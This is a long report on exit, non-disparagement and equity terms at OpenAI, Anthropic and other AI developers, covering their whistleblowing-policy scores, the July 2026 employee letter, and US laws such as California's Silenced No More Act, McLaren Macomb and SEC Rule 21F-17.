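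Suppose the employee with 2,400 vested units could sell them for $500 each in the next tender offer. If OpenAI cancels them, she loses $1.2 million. If it shuts her out of every tender offer, she still owns units worth $1.2 million on paper, but she can't sell them privately without OpenAI's consent. In that case, Altman could still say truthfully that the company had not taken back anyone's equity.

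Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used or planned to use this tactic. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, but did not address people who had refused to sign. The reply also appears to conflict with a later Fortune (2024) report that earlier tender offers had penalised former staff who joined competitors.

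Daniel Kokotajlo, who left after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more powerful, refused to sign the exit agreement. He said publicly that doing so meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, which would include his. Both statements can be true, since he had to decide based on what the company had told him at the time.

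### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

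The next day, 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that the company had never used it, that it should never have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

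No evidence has emerged that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested units. This is a weak defence, because the company would have had reason to cancel units only when someone refused to sign, and few people refused.

The claim that the leaders did not know is harder to accept. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents suggest Altman did know, because he signed the equity agreement. But the rule cancelling a departing employee's units is on page 51, and a chief executive can sign a long contract on his lawyers' advice without reading every page. Altman's signature makes him responsible for the rule, but it is only moderate evidence that he knew about it.

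The evidence about Kwon is stronger. His name, as general counsel, is on the termination letter, which is about two pages long and states the threat in plain language. Diane Yoon, then head of the people team, signed it as well, and the release names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as its signatory. The letter shows that the company already knew the provision existed, but Kwon could reply that his team realised only in April 2024 how bad it was. The change of tactics against the employee who hired a lawyer also suggests that someone at OpenAI was thinking about how to make him sign, though Vox could not establish who had authorised the change.

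Altman and other executives answered questions about the contracts at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox had asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge. In reply, Kwon apologized for the distress caused to former staff but did not explain how it had happened.

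### The withdrawal

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to CNBC. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

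OpenAI had a reason for the exception, since it could not release itself from its own half of a mutual promise, but it could have offered to release the employee from hers. Mutual clauses were probably most common among senior people with enough bargaining power to negotiate them, and such people also tend to know the most. Piper wrote that the people with mutual clauses included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the Anthropic leaders who had once worked at OpenAI.

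Former employees used the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to compare the messages they had received. OpenAI told one person that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" and told another that it was releasing them from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". The release protects critics more firmly, because a company can change its intentions more easily than it can take back a release. But it covers only two promises, while the first message covers the whole agreement.

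OpenAI released one person, who had left when it was still only a non-profit, from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause, so they did not feel free to say that the non-disparagement clause had existed. They wrote to the company's HR team and got permission before saying anything in public. Their caution was reasonable because, under the 2024 version of the release at least, waiving one provision did not waive any other unless OpenAI expressly said so.

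Another former employee asked whether an email could change the contract, since the release could only be amended in writing signed by both sides. The same paragraph of the release treats waiving a provision separately from amending the agreement, which weakens the objection. It would also be hard for OpenAI to sue someone for relying on a promise it had made in writing to hundreds of people and repeated to the press. Still, a former employee with a signed document freeing them from the terms would not need to make these arguments.

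The larger uncertainty was whether everyone had received the message. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The LessWrong post argued that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone, since few people had confirmed their release. Piper disagreed in the comments. All of the half a dozen or so former employees she had spoken to before the change later told her that they had been released, and many others confirmed it afterwards. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a message. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI released them if they wrote to HR.

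Anyone still bound by the secrecy clause would have been unable to contradict her in public, but she thought it likely that someone would have contacted her anonymously. Although her contacts were not a random sample of former staff, she had better information than anyone counting public announcements, because most people have ordinary reasons not to make one, such as wanting to stay out of a public row.

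### How many people signed

According to the LessWrong post, over 500 people may have signed these agreements, but only five had publicly reported being released from them when the post appeared. The 500 figure is an estimate of how many people had left OpenAI. The post's contributors compiled an incomplete list of former staff and assumed that most had signed because refusing could cost them so much.

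Some people on the list had not signed. One had left before any of their equity vested and was never under a non-disparagement agreement, and others reported that OpenAI had not offered them one. The post originally named at least nine former employees who now worked on AI safety or policy. After it appeared, three of them said they had never signed, and a fourth said OpenAI had recently released her. If a third of the whole list had not signed, the number of signers would be about 330, not 500. But nine people in unusual jobs are a poor basis for a projection, and some of the other five may not have signed either.

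However, the list left out some former employees who may have signed, which raises the estimate. A figure in the low hundreds seems likely, but only OpenAI has the records to confirm it.

The agreement also did not necessarily silence everyone who signed it. One signer, who went on to work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still affected their behaviour, mainly because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. They thought confidentiality, the labs' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to seem neutral did more to suppress criticism. Another former employee suspected that some signers had never noticed the clause.

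These accounts come from people willing to discuss the subject publicly, who may be less intimidated than the rest. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, also publicly criticised its safety culture on the day Piper's article appeared, six days before the company began releasing people from their agreements. It isn't clear whether he had signed one.

The post's main concern was trust. It proposed that former employees who were free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others easier to interpret. A former employee replied that people who evaluate AI or advise governments seldom disparage companies in public anyway, so the clause would rarely affect their work. That is probably true most of the time, but it doesn't address disclosure. Readers can take a policy adviser's equity in OpenAI into account when she writes about the company, but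 they can't allow for a secret promise not to disparage it, even if the promise never influences what she writes.

### Selling the equity since 2024

OpenAI's May 2024 message protected former employees from having their vested equity cancelled, but it did not settle who could take part in tender offers. Vox noted this gap and called on the company to promise not to exclude people for refusing to sign an exit agreement or for criticising OpenAI.

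CNBC (2024) reported in June that OpenAI had held three tender rounds, the first in mid-2021 and the latest between November 2023 and March 2024. Former staff usually sold months after current staff. Company messages also suggested that future rounds for donating equity to charity would probably be open only to active employees. OpenAI had already prevented the METR evaluator from donating their equity or giving it to a colleague, so they had made a binding pledge to donate 80% of the eventual proceeds.

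Later that month, OpenAI changed its rules so that current and former employees would take part in its annual tender offers on equal terms, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The company announced the change through the software it uses to manage equity. The change followed public complaints from current and former staff about the company's exit agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

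Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his senior colleagues could potentially sell any OpenAI equity they still held in SoftBank's December 2024 tender offer, which took place under the new policy. If the head of OpenAI's main competitor can sell, the old penalty for joining a rival no longer applies. Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report* says former staff also took part in the $6.6 billion sale of October 2025. Some participants put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

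These rules are better for former staff than the old ones, but they are only a policy, and the 2023 agreement let the manager choose who could sell. A former employee with unsold units therefore still depended to some extent on OpenAI's goodwill.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, converting the old units into standard equity, and in January 2026 it moved to ordinary restricted stock units, according to The National Law Review. The 2023 agreement may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to someone who joins OpenAI today. The May 2024 promise referred to "Vested Units". Altman's statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" was broader, but a public post protects employees less than a term in the new award agreements would.

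No court seems to have ruled on whether the threat was lawful. The *Musk v. Altman* trial in spring 2026 concerned OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit, and the jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late.

### How unusual the threat was

The lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". People who leave technology companies lose vested equity more often than that might suggest, so the reason they lose it matters.

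Departing employees most often lose vested options by missing the deadline to exercise them. Tax rules for one popular type of option reserve their best treatment for people who exercise within three months of leaving, and many companies set a deadline of 90 days. Suppose Dana leaves a private company with 10,000 vested options at an exercise price of $2, and the shares are now worth $10. She must pay $20,000 within 90 days to exercise them all, and may also owe tax on a paper gain of $80,000, for shares she can't yet sell. Many people in her position let their options lapse. This can cost a former employee as much as OpenAI's threat would have, but the company asks only for the price of the shares and leaves her free to criticise it.

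Skype is a closer precedent. When Microsoft agreed to buy the company in 2011, a former employee named Yee Lee found that his vested options would earn him nothing. Skype's private-equity owners had set terms that let the company buy back a former employee's shares at the price he had paid, leaving him no gain. The term was in a separate partnership agreement, much as OpenAI's cancellation rule was in its holding company's documents. Skype used this power, whereas OpenAI says it never used its own. But Skype took the gain because people had left before the sale, and Lee could not have kept it by promising to stay quiet.

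According to press reports in 2024, SpaceX reserved even wider powers. It could buy back vested shares within six months of someone's departure, and pay nothing for them if it had dismissed the person for cause. It could also bar people from tender offers for dishonesty towards the company or for breaking its written policies. The rule about breaking policies comes closest to OpenAI's threat, because a company's policies may restrict what staff say to outsiders, and a SpaceX employee who spoke to a reporter might reasonably fear losing the chance to sell. But SpaceX penalised conduct it regarded as wrong, whereas OpenAI's employees could lose their equity for declining to make a new promise.

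| Terms | What put vested equity at risk | What the person could lose | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary options | Missing the exercise deadline, often 90 days after leaving | The options | Pay the exercise price in time |
| Skype, 2011 | Leaving before the company's sale | The whole gain in value | Stay until the sale |
| SpaceX, as reported in 2024 | Dismissal for cause, or for tender offers, dishonesty or breaking policy | The shares, or the chance to sell them | Avoid anything the company could treat as misconduct |
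| OpenAI, until May 2024 | Not signing the release, or breaking it later | The units, or the chance to sell them | Sign, and never disparage the company |

Sarah Wynn-Williams alleged that Facebook similarly withheld her expenses until she signed, but her allegation concerns one dismissed executive, while OpenAI's condition was in its standard paperwork.

Benton-Hayes was therefore probably right that the threat was unusual, if "unusual" refers to the condition OpenAI attached and not to losing vested equity in general. But the evidence is thin. People learned about Skype's terms because an angry former employee publicised them, and about OpenAI's because Kokotajlo refused to sign and others leaked their papers. OpenAI's provision had existed since 2019, and the secrecy clause helped keep it out of the news for about five years. Another company could be using the same terms today without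 anyone outside knowing.

"Egregious" is a moral judgement, and OpenAI had a possible defence against it. Under the 2023 agreement, employees' units always depended on their signing a release when they left. OpenAI could argue that employees never owned the units outright, so it was applying a condition of the grant, not taking anything back. Many companies want departing staff to release legal claims. Attaching that condition to equity instead of severance is harsh, but anyone who reads the agreement can see it.

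The defence works for the release of claims but is much weaker for the promise of silence, which was not in the equity agreement and which employees first saw when they resigned. By then they had done the work, and OpenAI was giving them a week to decide, under terms they could discuss with hardly anyone. An employee who had read all of her equity agreement before joining would have known that she might have to give up her right to sue, but would have had no reason to expect that she would also have to give up her right to criticise the company.

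## Terms at Anthropic and other AI developers

After OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in May 2024, people began asking what its rivals required of departing staff, starting with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, which has a reputation for being more cautious about safety than other leading labs, as Mills (2026) notes in *Scoop*.

### The accusation and Anthropic's reply

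In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise. He said his claim was based on private information he could not share. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do.

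An anonymous claim about a secret agreement is weak evidence, and the first replies did little to test it. Two current employees said they were under no such agreement, but another participant pointed out that OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, because OpenAI presented the clause only when people left. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 gave a more useful reply, saying the company had not offered them such an agreement, which suggests Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign one.

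Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, then confirmed most of the accusation. He wrote that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He called the terms standard and said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. He conceded that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and said that Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

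It is fair to call the clause "standard" in severance agreements, since the common templates contain it. The word fits employment contracts less well, because law firms usually leave the clause out of their hiring templates, and someone who accepts it on joining gets no severance in return.

McCandlish promised people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He added that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal them.

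Habryka called that last remark a lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers to mention the clause. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden this, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then clarified that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever their agreement said. Habryka still wanted a plain statement that such agreements had existed, which McCandlish had not quite given.

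His critics also asked whether the company was keeping the right to enforce the clause against criticism unrelated to safety. The clarification didn't settle this. It directed people with concerns about their agreements to HR, and stated that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or management therefore had no general assurance that the clause wouldn't be enforced, and had to ask.

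If Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June, it started nine days after OpenAI's withdrawal and before Habryka's accusation, which counts in its favor. But deleting a clause from a template doesn't help people who have already signed it, and Anthropic told the public about the clauses only after Habryka did. One participant, a startup founder, replied that legal changes take time and that much less was at stake than at OpenAI.

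### Neel Nanda's agreement

Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, before he had any equity to lose. He received a cash payment under his separation agreement and later published its two main clauses.

In the first, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, including Anthropic's directors, officers and employees. The exceptions covered disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law, reports of crimes to the police and of regulatory breaches to regulators, and participation in investigations. In the second, both sides agreed to keep secret the agreement's existence, its terms and the circumstances that led to his departure.

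Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate changes. It suggested one but was willing to pay for another of his choice. Nanda thought this was unusually decent, though it may be less unusual in Britain, where employees generally need independent advice before they can validly waive their statutory claims. Even with a lawyer, he did not contest the hidden clause. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered declining the agreement.

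After the public discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and the company freed him from both clauses entirely, not only on safety matters. He then said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that the company was too willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race between labs, without explaining its position clearly enough in public.

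This is mild criticism, and it shows that a hidden clause also makes praise less credible. For about two years, anyone who heard Nanda speak well of Anthropic could not have known that he had promised not to speak badly of it. His praise is more credible now that he is free to criticize the company. His release is only one case, though, and Anthropic might have been less accommodating to a harsher critic.

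A later account by a critic of Anthropic, based on an unnamed source, claims that at least one other employee asked the company to remove the non-disparagement clause and that it refused. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. If true, the refusal matters more than the clause's presence in a template, because a company may copy a clause without thinking about it, but refusing to remove it is a deliberate choice.

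### Between ordinary severance and OpenAI

The table compares Nanda's agreement with the usual severance terms and with OpenAI's exit papers.

| | Ordinary severance | Anthropic, Nanda's agreement | OpenAI, until May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leaver got for signing | Pay the company did not owe | A cash payment | Equity the leaver had already vested |
| What refusing put at risk | That pay | That payment | The equity, or the chance to sell it |
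| Who promised not to disparage | The worker, sometimes both sides | Both sides | The leaver, unless they negotiated a mutual clause |
| Which remarks the promise covered | Varies, often true remarks too | Any disparaging or untrue remark | Disparaging remarks reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| What the leaver had to keep secret | Usually the terms | The terms, the existence and the reasons for leaving | The terms |

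Anthropic's agreement had the financial terms of an ordinary severance deal. McCandlish, Nanda and Habryka all gave accounts consistent with this, and Habryka had no reason to protect the company. The agreement's speech restrictions were closer to OpenAI's and in some ways stricter. They expressly covered the agreement's existence, which OpenAI's clause did not, and Nanda could breach them with a remark even if he had not meant to harm anyone's reputation. The only significant concession was that Anthropic also had to keep quiet about him.

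Habryka argued that the two companies' agreements had a similarly bad effect on public discussion. For any one signer he is probably right, since a hidden promise misleads listeners whether the company paid for it with severance or with the signer's own shares. But fewer people probably made the promise at Anthropic, because most people who resign never receive a severance offer, and those who do can refuse it more easily than they could give up vested equity. The number of people who signed at Anthropic is not public.

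OpenAI automatically released former staff from non-disparagement clauses, unless the clause was mutual. Anthropic let everyone disclose the clause and promised not to enforce it against safety concerns, but otherwise released people on request. Nanda's clause was mutual, so he would have done worse under OpenAI's rule.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Some of Google DeepMind's British contracts contain a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Like the non-US terms McCandlish mentioned, it binds people whether or not they accept money on leaving. When staff objected in October 2026, Google promised not to enforce the clause, much as Anthropic had with its own terms in 2024. Anthropic also said it would remove the terms from its standard agreements.

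The evidence on Meta comes from its layoff agreements and its case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and concerns the company as a whole. It shows that Meta is willing to enforce a promise of silence, but not what Meta asks of departing AI researchers today.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued the lab at about $250 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If xAI's staff now hold SpaceX equity under SpaceX's buy-back and tender-offer terms reported in 2024, speaking to a reporter could cost them money even without a non-disparagement clause. SpaceX may have changed those terms since then, or kept different ones for xAI.

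The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, mentions Microsoft in its index only as one of the large companies that are highly transparent about their internal whistleblowing systems. Some of these companies publish yearly statistics on those systems. This transparency concerns how Microsoft handles reports from its staff, not what it asks them to sign.

### Published whistleblowing policies

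A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing, who investigates, and how the company will protect those who report. It is relevant to exit terms because a company can use it to state that no confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement prevents reports about safety.

AIWI, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, compared six labs in *AI Companies* and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. When AIWI campaigned for the others to do the same, one company, which it did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In November 2025 Anthropic still had no public policy but planned to share more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic had published its policy by July 2026.

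The institute scores these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, two of which directly concern speech. One is whether the company states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. The other is whether it protects people who go to the media responsibly, after other channels have failed or when the public is in imminent danger. The table gives both scores for July 2026, along with the average over all points for that month and in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

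| Company | Full policy public | NDAs can't block safety reports | Media disclosure protected | Average, Nov 2025 | Average, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google | No | 9 | 10 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | No | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | No | 0 | 0 | Not rated | 0.5 |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also scored 0 on both points about speech.

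The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero here can reflect either missing information or a bad policy. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the institute relied on answers from the year before. Mistral, a French lab, says it has a whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. Meta did answer, and its average more than doubled. But the institute concluded that Meta had undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

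Google's scores are the hardest to reconcile with its contracts. It got 9 for saying that such agreements can't block safety reports and full marks for protecting disclosure to the media, while some of its British researchers were barred for life from disparaging the company. These can both be true because the policy covers whistleblowing, which is narrower than criticism. It protects a researcher who reports a concealed test failure, but not one who writes that Google spends too little on safety. Google gave the institute much of this information in a survey and has not published a full policy, so outsiders can't check the wording.

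Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. It scored 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while OpenAI and Google both scored 10. The same weakness came up in the 2024 discussion, where an Anthropic employee said that anonymous reports went by default to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the scaling policy, or else to the board through Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Another participant said that staff would want a different contact if their concern was about the chief executive.

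OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has a different weakness. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In July 2026 the institute gave the policy only 3 out of 10 for having an independent person or department receive reports, which suggests that OpenAI had not fixed this. Transformer also noted that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that people who lose their jobs may lose large future payouts. The policy may therefore not reassure employees with unvested equity.

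All these scores rate what companies have written or told the institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they predate the October dispute at Google and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn. In November 2025, the institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) stated that there had been no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI since its previous edition that summer. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the company has retaliated since then.

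### People who left in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public post warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there for four months and told Mills that the company's equity starts to vest after six, so he gave up only equity he had not yet earned.

He cited that loss to support his credibility, saying he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The same rule works against people who stay, because an employee who fears being dismissed for speaking out has to weigh the loss of all her future equity instalments. It would be hard to show, in court or under a whistleblowing policy, that this fear kept her quiet.

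Coxon's freedom to speak is consistent with McCandlish's account, in which Anthropic asked for silence only in severance agreements and some foreign contracts. It is weak evidence for that account, though, because a company has little reason to offer severance to someone who resigns after four months. His case is a better test of OpenAI's promises, because he worked there before joining Anthropic, still holds OpenAI equity, and warned about the whole industry, including OpenAI. Under the terms OpenAI used before May 2024, someone in his position would have had to worry about losing that equity over such a post.

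He also told the Wall Street Journal that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Reporter.gr adds that another safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in the year to pursue poetry and also warned publicly that the world was in danger. So at least two people left the company in 2026 and criticized the industry, but as far as these reports show, neither attacked Anthropic in particular, which means a non-disparagement clause might not have covered what they said.

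The reply from inside Anthropic is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), answered publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His reply suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of criticism from its senior researchers, but a junior employee might not be able to count on the same tolerance.

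### What the July letter tests

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories came from nearly a dozen companies (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), including Microsoft, Mistral and the newer lab Thinking Machines (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*).

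The letter shows that staff at these companies can sign a public statement about the dangers of their work. It is much weaker evidence that they can criticise their employers, because its text blames competition between companies and countries and accuses no company of wrongdoing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies welcomed the letter (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Staff at either company who signed were therefore agreeing with one of its leaders.

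Signatures were also spread unevenly across companies. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July that divides each company's signatures by the number of people LinkedIn lists as its staff.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

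These shares do not reliably rank the companies by how free their employees feel. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI, since many joined because of its emphasis on safety, and its leaders' signatures made signing easy. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, while the LinkedIn figures cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople.

Signatures from Google and Meta employees are stronger evidence of freedom to speak, because neither company had endorsed the letter. Google responded with a general statement about developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. The signatories included Google's vice-president for AI safety, Meta's chief AI scientist and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Under the protocol Meta is drafting, employees' reports about catastrophic risks would go to whoever holds Yue's post, among others. A company would be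 reluctant to punish people this senior, so their signatures are only moderate evidence about other employees.

The comments published with the letter went further than its text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as locked in a deadly race, and his colleague Micah Carroll worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up with development. Both wrote under their own names and in a personal capacity. Neither disclosed anything confidential, so their comments did not test the rules on sensitive information that OpenAI says the three dismissed researchers later broke.

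Zvi noted that xAI was the one company conspicuously missing from the list. Its staff may have feared the consequences of signing, disagreed with the letter or never received it, and we can't tell which from the signatures.

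## What the law stops a company from forbidding

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to release people from their clauses, but some laws override a clause whether or not the company agrees. Most of these laws protect workers who report unlawful conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes the same complaint about whistleblower laws.

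Suppose Dana next works as a safety engineer at an AI lab in California. The lab lays her off and gives her three months' pay for signing the law firm's severance template. She believes that, before releasing a model, the lab allowed two days for a safety test that needed two weeks. The test was lawful, and she wants to tell a reporter about it.

Telling the reporter would breach the template's non-disparagement clause, even if every word is true. If the lab never published the test schedule, it would probably breach her confidentiality agreement too. Only the confidentiality agreement might prevent her from writing to a regulator, because the non-disparagement clause covers statements to groups such as the media, customers and colleagues, but not to government agencies.

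### Harassment and other unlawful conduct

Since January 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has barred employers in the state from using confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The law covers contracts that people sign to get or keep a job and agreements they sign on leaving. Employers must also add a sentence, which Arnow-Richman and colleagues quote, telling workers that they may discuss harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful".

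The required sentence doesn't limit whom an employee may tell, so Dana could tell a reporter that her manager had harassed her. She wouldn't have to prove that the conduct was illegal, since a reasonable belief is enough. But she knows that the rushed test was lawful, so the act doesn't release her from her promise not to criticise it.

The act also gives departing workers at least five business days to consider a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that requirement.

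The federal Speak Out Act, which President Biden signed in December 2022, applies nationwide but covers a much narrower subject. It stops courts from enforcing confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses against people who allege sexual assault or harassment, so it doesn't protect a worker who criticizes safety testing. It applies only to clauses agreed to before the dispute arose, which mostly limits it to hiring contracts. If a worker complains of harassment, loses her job and then signs a severance agreement, the act doesn't cover that agreement because she signed it after the dispute began.

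Employers can also get around a law of this kind if it names only one type of clause. Gough reports in *Breaking the Silence* that after New Jersey restricted NDAs about workplace misconduct in 2019, some employers' lawyers began recommending non-disparagement clauses instead. One of them thought only "an extraordinary plaintiff" would risk a settlement by testing such a clause. California's act avoids this problem by covering both types of clause.

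Arnow-Richman and colleagues explain that federal trade-secret law also makes employees immune from liability if they reveal trade secrets while reporting unlawful behaviour, and that employers have to put a notice of this in their contracts. The immunity covers confidential reports to the government or a lawyer. It would let Dana hand over the test records if she suspected a crime, but not publish them.

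### The labour board and severance terms

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the NLRB ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered severance to 11 permanently furloughed workers under an agreement that barred them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the agreement's terms. The board held that an employer breaks federal labour law by offering such broad restrictions, even if it never sues to enforce them, because they discourage workers from discussing pay and conditions with one another, a union, the press or the board itself.

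The decision overturned two 2020 rulings that were friendlier to employers. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024, but took no position on whether the board had been right to overturn those rulings. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew his predecessor's guidance, which gave the decision a broad interpretation. The decision still stood in mid-2026, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law. A later board can overturn it, as the 2023 board did with the earlier rulings.

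*McLaren Macomb* covers most private-sector employees who are not supervisors, so the judge in the Meta case could apply it to thousands of laid-off staff. A researcher who manages a team may fall outside it. The decision protects speech about working conditions, so it helps Dana if she tells the reporter that the lab made testers work until midnight to finish. If she adds that two days were too few to detect dangerous behaviour, the board would probably not protect her, because she is criticising the product, as in the nursing-home case.

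This makes the decision more useful to AI staff than it first appears, since rushed tests often leave testers exhausted. But a journalist would mainly want to know whether the model was safe, and an accurate quotation might well cover both the testers' working conditions and the model's safety.

### The rule against impeding reports to the SEC

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, forbids anyone to hinder a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It expressly forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such reports. The SEC adopted the rule in 2011, and it applies to both private and listed companies.

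The SEC doesn't have to show that a company silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, it fined the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality form, though it knew of nobody the form had kept from reporting. So OpenAI's main defence of its equity terms, that it had never used them, would be weak here.

The SEC also pays people for useful tips. In a case with penalties above $1 million, the award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, so a tip that leads to a $20 million penalty can earn $2 million to $6 million. Some companies have let departing staff report to the SEC but made them give up any award. The SEC treats this as a violation too, because it removes a reason to come forward.

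The table sets out some of the SEC's cases against companies of different kinds.

| Company | Year | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, engineering | 2015 | Staff in internal investigations needed the legal department's approval to discuss them outside | $130,000 |
| NeuStar, technology | 2016 | A non-disparagement clause covered remarks to the SEC, and a breach could cost nearly all the severance | $180,000 |
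| Activision Blizzard, video games | 2023 | Former staff had to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information | $35 million, which also covered failures in the company's disclosure controls |
| D. E. Shaw, hedge fund | 2023 | Departing staff had to state that they had filed no complaints before they could receive deferred pay | $10 million |
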